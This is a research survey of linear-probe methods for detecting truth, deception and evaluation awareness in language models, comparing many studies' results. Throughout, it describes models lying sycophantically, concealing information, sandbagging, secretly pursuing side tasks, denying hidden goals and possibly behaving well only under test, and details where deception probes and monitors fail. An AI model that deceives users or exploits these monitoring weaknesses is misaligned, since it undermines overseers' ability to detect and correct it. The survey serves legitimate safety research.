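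*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared some of their results with classifiers that used only the statements' words and letter sequences, with no language model. The table gives accuracies, where chance is 0.50.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | LLaMA-2-13B probe | LLaMA-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
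| "x is larger than y" | "x is smaller than y" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A simple rule can explain the score of 0.00. A classifier can learn that "larger than" statements tend to be true when they start with a high number and end with a low one, which gets "smaller than" statements backwards. The 13B probe did almost as badly, so it may have learned something similar. The last row is strong evidence that its probe learned something more general, since the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary. It also shows that a probe can benefit from training on opposites without seeing the word "not".

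Truth can also correlate with likelihood. Truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text in the city statements. The correlation was −0.63 in the negated statements, because the model assigns the highest probability to "France" as the country following "The city of Paris is not in". As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 passages unrelated to factual truth, each ending in either the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) or its 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative. Likelihood alone therefore doesn't explain the success of the truth probes.

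Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect a model's output. They added each direction to the activations for false Spanish translations and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true, where 0 is no effect and 1 means it treats false statements as it treats true ones. In the 13B model, the difference of means for cities scored 0.77, and including negated cities raised this to 0.85. In contrast, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements reduced the score from 0.71 to 0.26, although it made the probe more accurate on the same translations. The direction for likely text scored 0.70. Likely and true translations are nearly the same, so this test can't separate likelihood from truth well.

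### Layers, instructions and fine-tuning

Marks and Tegmark noticed that the directions for cities and negated cities rotate as the 13B model processes a statement. They are opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. The calculation above gives this sequence if association dominates at first and truth gradually overtakes it. The two directions, $u+v$ and $u-v$, are opposite when $u$ is negligible, perpendicular when $u$ and $v$ have equal length, and identical when $v$ is negligible.

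In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) analysed a single model layer and found a plane containing two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The other works for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. Their classifier, which uses both directions, reached 94% accuracy on simple statements.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) argue that the plane reflects a transition partway through the model. They trained a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layers 4 to 10 and became high in the middle layers. At layer 7, the reversing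 direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. A researcher who chose a layer only by accuracy on affirmative statements could therefore choose layer 4, where the probe scores nearly all false negated statements above true ones.

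Probes from later layers still had trouble with statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on these five-city statements, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about truth that the first probe did not detect. Harder statements were also longer, so Poulis and colleagues can't rule out an effect of length.

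Instructions also changed the directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those without an instruction. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions, so for truth probes, including a request for judgement can matter more than its wording. With an instruction, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred to simple facts with an AUROC of 0.96, but without one it transferred poorly. A nonsense phrase of the same length did not have this benefit, and the question without "Answer:" barely changed the directions.

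Probe results also depend on how the model was trained. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements about cities in two base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. On negated statements, the probes had AUROCs of about 0.18 in OLMo 2 and 0.16 in Apertus (converted from the paper's measure of sensitivity). After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, new probes trained in the same way scored about 0.69 and 0.98. Probes trained on the negated statements themselves were perfect both before and after fine-tuning. The base models' activations therefore already separated true from false negated statements, but probes trained on affirmative statements picked up a different property.

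### Transfer between kinds of truth

New statements can also differ from the training data in ways other than negation. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark often used for this purpose. The probe was 82% accurate on held-out questions from the benchmark but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, less than the 63% they got by asking the model whether an answer was correct. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on types of task absent from the training data. The variety of datasets mattered more than the amount of data, since an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good performance.

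Azizian and colleagues were less successful with seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their probes predicted whether a model's own answer was correct, instead of judging a statement supplied by the researcher. Probes transferred between similar sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between other datasets. Probes trained on six datasets also did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. Neither a more complex probe nor the best weighted sum of the six separate directions closed the gap. Azizian and colleagues concluded that models have many "geometries of truth", specific to different tasks.

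In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of truths and lies in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. They then added two kinds of lie. In the sycophantic lies, the model abandoned its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The control kept the same question and user biography, but the user preferred the model's original answer. In what they call expectation-inverted lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counts as a lie because it departs from what the user asked for.

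Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, partly because of how Ying and colleagues labelled its training statements. Labelling the same statements by literal truth would have reversed the probe's direction and given an AUROC of 0.72, so the probe had picked up some literal truth.

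A probe trained on all the domains together still scored highly on every one. It can't have relied on literal truth alone, because it had to classify false statements as lies in the ordinary data and true statements as lies in the inverted data. Research on probes for intent to deceive would need to test whether such a probe detects dishonesty more generally.

Ying and colleagues also question the use of angles as evidence of separate truth directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two probes can be almost perpendicular because they differ along dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. The researchers therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

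$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This measure explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, even though the ordinary cosine for most pairs of domains was near zero. This weakens Azizian and colleagues' argument from perpendicular directions, but not their finding that the probes transferred poorly.

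### Three readings of the evidence

These results could mean that models have no general truth direction. That would explain why Azizian and colleagues could not build a good probe for one task from probes for others, and why probes for facts miss sycophantic lies. It would not easily explain why probes transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, or among Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth. The results may disagree partly because the studies probed for different things. The correctness of a model's own arithmetic answer may affect its activations differently from the truth of somebody else's sentence about Paris.

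Another reading is that a general truth direction exists but probes trained on narrow data miss it. This fits the negation failure best, since training on opposites largely fixes that failure and Laubrock's base models already contained the information. It also fits the benefit that Liu and colleagues found from varied data. The success of joint training is weaker evidence, because even if each domain had a separate, perpendicular truth direction, the sum of those directions would still separate true from false in every domain. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this. Their probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than a specialised probe on each dataset. Leaving a whole domain out of training is a better test, and its results range from about 70% accuracy in Liu and colleagues' study to large losses in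 Azizian and colleagues'.

Ying and colleagues believe that general and specific truth directions coexist. After removing the directions that several domains shared, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were near chance in the others. This is good evidence for specific directions, but the shared directions could still be sums of specific ones. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why steering along the general direction made a model slightly worse at answering factual questions.

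The remaining reading is that the outcome depends on the model's capability and the layer. This explains the reversal in early layers and why the 13B probe failed on "smaller than" statements while the 70B probe was near chance. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) likewise found that lie detectors improved with capability across 31 models told or tempted to lie, though most dropped sharply on models trained to lie. But the 70B probe did much worse than the 13B one on negated cities, perhaps because of the layers chosen. Ying and colleagues found that probes for factual truth detected sycophantic lies better in the base version of Llama-70B (AUROC 0.74) than in the chat version (0.62). Further training, which corrected negation in Laubrock's models, seems to have made sycophancy harder to detect.

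Together, the second and third readings explain the problem with negation, since either the right training statements or a later layer can fix it. They explain sycophantic lies less well, because probes for facts detected these lies poorly even in a 70-billion-parameter model at a layer chosen for good transfer. Adding sycophantic lies to the training data solved that problem, but the researchers had to know in advance which kind of lie to add.

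## Honest and deceptive instructions used to train deception probes

Researchers can train a probe on the intention to deceive, hoping that different lies share it, instead of listing every kind of lie in advance. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They wrote the model's replies themselves, using true facts from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, and ran the model on each fact twice, changing only the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation). One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a dishonest person. They then trained a linear classifier to identify, from the activations, which instruction the model had received. The deception score for a new response is the classifier's average output over its tokens.

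Training omits the last five tokens of each fact. "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." becomes "The blue whale is the", which the model could still continue with "largest" or "smallest". Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the cut stops the probe from relying on whether the statement is true. Truth alone could not separate the two classes because both contain the same words, but a completed true fact contradicts the dishonest instruction, and a classifier could learn to detect that contradiction instead of an intention to deceive.

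Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests for behaviors such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). They also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest ones. Cooney could reproduce these detection rates only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across responses instead of from each response's average. With the threshold corrected, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROCs, because they do not depend on a threshold.

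### How much the instruction pair matters

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of instructions, the facts, the tokens used and the layer, and scored the probes on 150 responses from three test sets. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%, which left 23.6% unexplained. When they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

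These percentages depend on the options in the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 57 instruction pairs for the study. Sixteen target a type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and 34 reword the general contrast, for example as "Always tell the truth" and "Always tell lies". The other seven are controls for behaviour that is not deceptive, such as joking. If the 2,000 probes included the controls, some of the 70.6% comes from probes that nobody would expect to detect lies. The researchers tried only three layers, so the layers varied little. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested the original pair at two widely separated layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Its AUROC on role-played falsehoods was 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22.

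Natarajan and colleagues take the result as evidence that the probes detect intent, because they argue that new instructions change the model's intention, whereas new facts change only the content. But new instructions can also change the role the model plays and what counts as obeying, so the probes may be responding to one of those instead. The 70.6% also doesn't show that different kinds of deception need different probes, since it would be just as high if one instruction pair were best for every kind.

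### Picking the best pair after the test

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether different lies need different probes by comparing the original pair with the targeted pairs on ten datasets. Five came from MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | Original pair | Best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
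| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The largest gain came from a pair that contrasts stating an inconvenient truth with giving a more convenient answer. The original probe's 0.374 is worse than chance, so reversing its output would have given 0.626. The targeted pair scores only 0.07 higher than that, although a user without labelled examples would not know to reverse the probe.

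One example suggests why the original probe got the order wrong. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to stress the company's commitment to safety, even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The original probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. A probe trained to contrast stating a fact with stating its opposite classified it correctly.

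The last column of the table is too optimistic, because the researchers picked each winner using the same responses they scored it on. Suppose that sixteen probes all had a true AUROC of 0.60, and that each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.04, which is about right for 200 responses. The highest of the sixteen scores would average 0.67 by luck alone. Real probes score the same responses and make similar errors, so luck would add less. Still, 0.797 is an upper bound, as Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge, and a user should expect a lower score.

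They also chose a single pair using only the 150 responses, which they kept out of the final test. It averaged 0.721, which is 0.032 above the original pair rather than 0.108 above it. This is a fairer estimate for a general-purpose probe, but it may understate the value of specialised probes, since one pair was used for all ten datasets.

Another check suggests that some of the remaining gap is real. The researchers split each dataset in half, picked the best targeted pair on one half and ranked all sixteen on the other. Over ten random splits per dataset, the chosen pair came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On MASK known facts, they chose the same pair in nine of the ten splits. But on the doubling-down set, the rankings in the two halves correlated at only 0.20, so luck may account for more of the gain there.

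Choosing a pair this way requires labelled examples of the deception in question, which could instead be used to train a probe directly. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of each dataset, the probes scored at least 0.993 on the remaining 20% in nine of the ten cases. Such a probe might rely on confounds specific to its dataset, but so might a probe trained with a pair chosen for its performance on that dataset.

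A user without labelled examples has to choose an instruction pair by its description, for instance by using the concealment pair to detect concealment. Natarajan and colleagues tested this approach on new scenarios in which they prompted the model either to use one of the sixteen types of deception or to avoid it. The matching pair beat the original pair in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in 8, compared with 3 expected from random ranking. Choosing by description therefore helps, but less than the high scores suggest, because although matched probes reached about 0.99 or more on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the other probes also did well on those types. The test also used instructions to produce deception, as the training did.

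Cooney tried the varied pairs on 31 models, using a test set with 64 different prompts that induce lying. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, fell slightly from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B. The test set mixes many motives for lying, so it provides little evidence about matching a probe to one of them. The results suggest that a pair's advantage on one model may disappear on a closely related model.

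### Role-play, obedience and other confounds

Von Klinski and colleagues examined what the probes respond to. They had three models answer 1,486 factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They scored each probe by how reliably it rated the assistant's true answers as more honest than the character's false ones. In this first test, the system prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a character prompt. For the second test, they put both answers after the character prompt. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with a third test in the last column.

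| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill instruction pair | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Zou instruction pair | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same statements and forced-opposite questions | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. It scored 0.819 when both answers followed the *assistant* prompt, so inserting a reply the model would not have given does not by itself explain the drop. The probe of Andy Zou and colleagues did much better, although its training data is almost the same, with "untruthful" in place of "dishonest". On Gemma 3 27B the order reversed: the Zou probe scored 0.201 and the Goldowsky-Dill probe 0.613. The probes also differ in layer and in how the researchers fitted them, so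 the change of word may explain little of the difference in scores.

The obedience test asks for a sum such as 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. One reply gives the right number in round brackets, and the other gives a wrong number in square brackets. The Goldowsky-Dill probe rated the wrong but obedient reply as more honest in 83% of comparisons. This may be because, in its training data, a true fact obeys the honest instruction and disobeys the dishonest one. Dropping the last five tokens should limit this, but the model may predict how a familiar fact ends. The probe trained on plain statements, without any instruction to be dishonest, failed in the same way. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that because developers train models to be honest, the models represent a falsehood partly as a breach of instructions.

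Their remedy resembles the use of negated statements to train truth probes. They added questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" with an instruction always to answer "No", inserted both "Yes" and "No" as replies, and labelled each reply by whether it was correct. In these examples the honest answer always disobeys the instruction and is also less likely. Adding them raised the AUROC under the character prompt from 0.885 to 0.975. This is stronger evidence than the perfect score on the obedience test, because none of the characters appeared in training, while the researchers designed the training data to remove the obedience confound.

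Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 3, the new probe scored only 0.693 on a Harry Potter wizard. In Gemma 4 31B, Cooney's probe, which reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?", was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests but scored 0.171 under the character prompts.

Some of these failures depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes, so a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it calls the Earth flat. Ying and colleagues instead count the *true* statements as lies in their expectation-inverted test, which uses Goldowsky-Dill's "dishonest person" instruction. No probe can satisfy both definitions on the same responses. The low scores on role-play are therefore a serious problem for catching false statements, but less clearly so for detecting the intent to deceive.

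Confounds also affect the data used to test probes. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined a test from the benchmark Liars' Bench in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. An instruction-pair probe at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked the lies well but detected none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses. Even a high AUROC would mean little on this test, because 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge and checking replies for such a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916.

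Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, where every lie and every honest reply read "I do not know the answer." They tested directions that contrast many deceptive characters with many honest ones, an approach proposed as an alternative to instruction pairs. Once the wording was identical, these directions separated lies from honest replies no better than random directions did at Llama's middle layer.

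### Lies without an instruction to lie

Outside experiments, models that deceive users usually haven't been instructed to do so. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In an instructed example, the model has information that a delivery vehicle needed human help, and the system prompt instructs it to fabricate an answer when a user asks about this. In a spontaneous example, the model compiles a factory's safety log and has information that reporting an injury will lead to heavy fines, but has no instruction to lie. Another model then judged whether each response was deceptive.

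Probes trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.893 on spontaneous deception. Part of the gap arises because spontaneous deception is harder to classify, since even probes trained on it reached only 0.934. Accuracy also depended heavily on the layer. In one run, the probe trained on instructed deception was at chance on spontaneous deception at layers 20 and 25 but reached 0.873 at layer 35.

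Luikham suggests that spontaneous examples make better training data because a judge labels them, which may make the probe less likely to rely on features of the setting. In the instructed data, the system prompt determines the label, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. These results come from one model and scenarios written by GPT-5 mini, and Luikham did not confirm that the scenarios are realistic.

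Luikham trained probes to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart. Probes trained on instructed examples classified new instructed examples perfectly, but recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous examples recognised 93% of spontaneous fabrications and 77% of spontaneous omissions. Instructions that name a type of deception may therefore be a poor way to find the signal for that type when it occurs spontaneously.

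### Matched probes or better training data

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, instead built a general dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. In many conversations, the user follows an honest or deceptive answer with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply "Yes" is true in some conversations and false in others, so a probe cannot detect deception from the word alone.

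The probes worked well in settings very different from this training data. In SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent secretly pursues a second task while doing its assigned work, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving at 153,000 training examples. Every smaller sample drew equally on all 28 sources of conversations, so this result shows the benefit of more data but not of more varied data.

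Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to have a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial is a lie if the model has the goal and honest if it doesn't. Across eight such models, the median AUROC was 0.908, whereas Cooney's instruction-pair probe had reached only about 0.75 on similar models. The data may not explain all of the improvement, because the new probe also combined several layers and used a follow-up question. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie did equally well, with a median of 0.913.

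With a follow-up question, researchers again have to choose a wording, and that choice can affect the results. In SHADE-Arena, changing the wording moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, but by at most 0.06 on the models with 9 billion parameters or more. For another set of long agent tasks, the researchers had trained a general probe but still had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false alarms.

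For false statements, the case for better general data is stronger. Forced-opposite questions about simple facts improved detection for characters that the probe had never seen, and the large dataset helped with hidden goals. The evidence for choosing a specialised instruction pair in advance comes mostly from instructed deception, and Luikham's results cast doubt on whether it applies to other kinds of deception. Al Zami and colleagues found that labelled lies are not always necessary. Excluding the hazardous-question test, a probe trained on all the other datasets averaged 0.915, while a direction built from role-played characters, without labelled lies, averaged 0.917.

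However, better data for detecting falsehoods will not cover every threat. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude statements that are true but misleading, so an organisation worried about concealment would still need examples of concealment. Luikham's results suggest that it should collect cases in which the model concealed something without being told to.

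## Prompt wording and the measurement of evaluation awareness

Researchers also build probes from contrasting prompts to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave well only during tests, and some models' responses do mention when a scenario is staged. If evaluation awareness grows with model size, safety tests will become less informative as models get larger. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported this growth across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no such growth across 11 models, and in one family the largest model scored lowest.

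### The score behind both studies

Both studies follow a method that Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. The method uses 203 multiple-choice questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" The model reads each question twice, once followed by the answer that fits evaluation and once by the answer that fits deployment (ordinary use). At each layer, the difference between the two average activations gives a direction. The researchers then project 400 new prompts onto this direction, half labelled as evaluation and half as deployment, and compute the AUROC for separating the two groups.

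Chaudhary and colleagues summarise each model by the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 over all layers $\ell$:

$$S = \max_{\ell}\,\left|\text{AUROC}_{\ell} - 0.5\right|.$$

If a model had three layers with AUROCs of 0.55, 0.36 and 0.61, their distances from 0.5 would be 0.05, 0.14 and 0.11, and the score would be 0.14. A reversed direction therefore counts as a success, and the score depends only on the layer farthest from 0.5. Manek reports the highest AUROC, and subtracting 0.5 from it gives the same kind of score.

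In Manek's results, the AUROC for Gemma 2 falls from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. For Qwen 2.5, it rises to 0.792 at 3 billion, drops to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovers. Across all 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of size is about −0.55. Across the 15 models that Chaudhary and colleagues tested, it is +0.60, but they left out the Qwen family because its scores looked anomalous and other researchers had reported that its training data included benchmark data.

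Earlier results suggest that the contrast set matters. Nguyen and colleagues used six contrast sets to build probes for Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs ranging from 0.642 to 0.829. The set of questions about being tested gave an AUROC of 0.816, and a set called Truthful Statements gave one almost as high, 0.795.

### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

To vary the wording systematically, Noël used six texts that tell a model it is being tested and six that tell it that it is in ordinary use. Pairing every test text with every ordinary-use text gives 36 wrappers, all placed around the same tasks. The table shows results for three of these wrappers on four sizes of Qwen 2.5. All three use the same test text, which says that human supervisors are watching the session, and differ only in the ordinary-use text.

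| Ordinary-use text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first wrapper would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one who chose the third would conclude that it shrinks. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation ranges from −0.988 to +0.939, and it is positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15. Some of these trends are fragile. The correlation of −0.82, for example, comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three models' scores differ by only 0.002.

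With four models per correlation, the reversals could easily be chance. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, the six wrappers that share a test text would include both signs with probability $1 - 2/64 = 0.969$, and this would happen for all six test texts with probability $0.969^6 = 0.83$. Both signs did appear for all six texts, but that proves little because it would probably happen by chance. Noël's better evidence comes from splitting the 400 scoring prompts into random halves and computing each wrapper's trend on both. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for using half the prompts. A wrapper's trend is thus largely reproducible on new prompts for the same four models, but a model of a fifth size might not fit it.

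Noël also describes a choice made after seeing the results. The first version of this analysis tested whether the two halves agreed on the sign of the trend, with a threshold of 0.75, and agreement was 0.700. Noël then looked only at the steepest quarter of the slopes, raised the threshold to 0.90 and got 0.978, which reversed the verdict. The final paper drops this test and relies on the 0.874.

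The directions also differ between wrappers. In ten models from four families, two directions built with the same wrapper on different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. With different wrappers, the average was 0.3749. This is still well above what unrelated directions would give, so the wrappers have something in common. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variation in the directions to a part that all wrappers share, 39.9% to the test text and 31.5% to the ordinary-use text.

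The tasks agree almost perfectly partly because the wrapper text stays the same while the tasks change. A single task was enough to recover almost the whole direction. More items do help with the question pairs that Manek used, whose wording varies from pair to pair. A direction from one of those pairs had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

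Noël analyses the scores with generalizability theory, a statistical framework that Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963. It distinguishes the object of measurement, which is whatever researchers use the scores to compare, from the facets, which are the conditions of measurement that could reasonably have been different. In an essay exam, the pupils are the object of measurement, while the examiners and essay topics are facets. The theory divides the variance in the scores into components for the object of measurement, each facet, and each interaction, such as the tendency of particular examiners to favour particular pupils.

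*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the theory with simulated data in which language models rate 120 written requests by learners of English. Repeated ratings from one prompt and one model have an agreement of about 0.93. But the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74 when other suitable prompts and models count as alternatives. Repeating the rating five times raises this to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88.

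For evaluation awareness, the object of measurement is the language model, and the facets are the wrappers and the items, which Noël divided into four blocks. With $k$ wrappers and $n$ blocks of items, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$R = \frac{V_M}{V_M + V_E}, \qquad V_E = \frac{V_{MW}}{k} + \frac{V_{MI}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}.$$

Here $V_M$ is the variance between models in their average score over all wrappers and items, and $V_E$ is the error variance. The model-by-wrapper interaction, $V_{MW}$, measures how much the differences between models depend on the wrapper, and $V_{MI}$ does the same for items. $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance. A wrapper that raises every model's score equally does not affect the result, because it does not change the ranking. The result lies between 0 and 1, and 0.80 is a common minimum.

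Noël's reported coefficients imply the relative sizes of the components. If $V_M$ is 1, then $V_{MW}$ is about 46, $V_{MI}$ about 3.4 and $V_{\text{rest}}$ about 33. Putting these values into the formula gives:

| Wrappers | Item blocks | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 / (1 + 46 + 0.85 + 8.25) | 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 / (1 + 46) | 0.021 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 / (1 + 4.6 + 0.85 + 0.83) | 0.14 |
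| Unlimited | 4 | 1 / (1 + 0.85) | 0.541 |

Adding items barely raises the reliability, because the 46 in the denominator stays the same. Adding wrappers shrinks that term, but even with unlimited wrappers, the researcher would need about 14 blocks of items instead of four to reach a reliability of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine wrappers would be enough to reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as Manek's published scores suggest.

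Differences between the models account for only 0.8% of the total variance in the scores. A simpler statistic, Kendall's W, leads to the same conclusion. It was 0.066, on a scale where 1 means that every wrapper ranks the four models in the same order and a value close to 0 means that the rankings have nothing in common.

These figures are low partly because the four models hardly differ. Averaged over all wrappers, their scores span 0.023, compared with 0.102 in Manek's published results. No method can reliably rank models that are nearly tied, and the same wrappers might do better on the much wider range of model sizes that Chaudhary and colleagues studied.

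The figures also depend on which wrappers count as versions of the same measurement. Kishore warns that a paraphrase is a different instrument if it changes what the prompt measures. Noël's test texts describe different situations, such as a leaderboard and a certification, and a model might have good reason to respond to them differently. Some of the ordinary-use texts include explicit statements that nobody is grading or recording the session, so they also contain the vocabulary of testing. Part of the large interaction may therefore arise because the wrappers pose different questions. This is a fair defence of a study of one kind of test, but not of a study that reports a model's evaluation awareness in general.

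Wording matters much less in some other measurements. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the same theory to a benchmark in which language models judge whether responses are safe. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge contributed 43.8%. Messing required all the prompts to keep the same task and scoring rules, a stricter condition than Noël's.

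### The same design on other models

The main analysis covers four models from one family, and Noël wrote all the wrappers. Noël repeated the design on two more families to check the results.

| Family | Sizes tested | Range of correlations | Positive | Variance due to the model | Reliability with one wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen 3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
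| OLMo 2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The last column uses a slightly different convention from the 0.018 above. In every family the wrapper can reverse the trend, and the model-by-wrapper interaction is larger than the differences between models, but the size of the problem varies widely across families. On OLMo 2, five out of six wrappers give a positive trend, so a researcher who picked one at random would usually find the same trend as Chaudhary and colleagues.

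Noël anticipates the objection that the wrappers are unusually diverse, and replies that both published correlations fall inside the range the wrappers produce. This is weak support, because a range from −0.988 to +0.939 includes almost every possible correlation. A better test would use wrappers that other researchers wrote for their own studies.

### Surface form and directions without content

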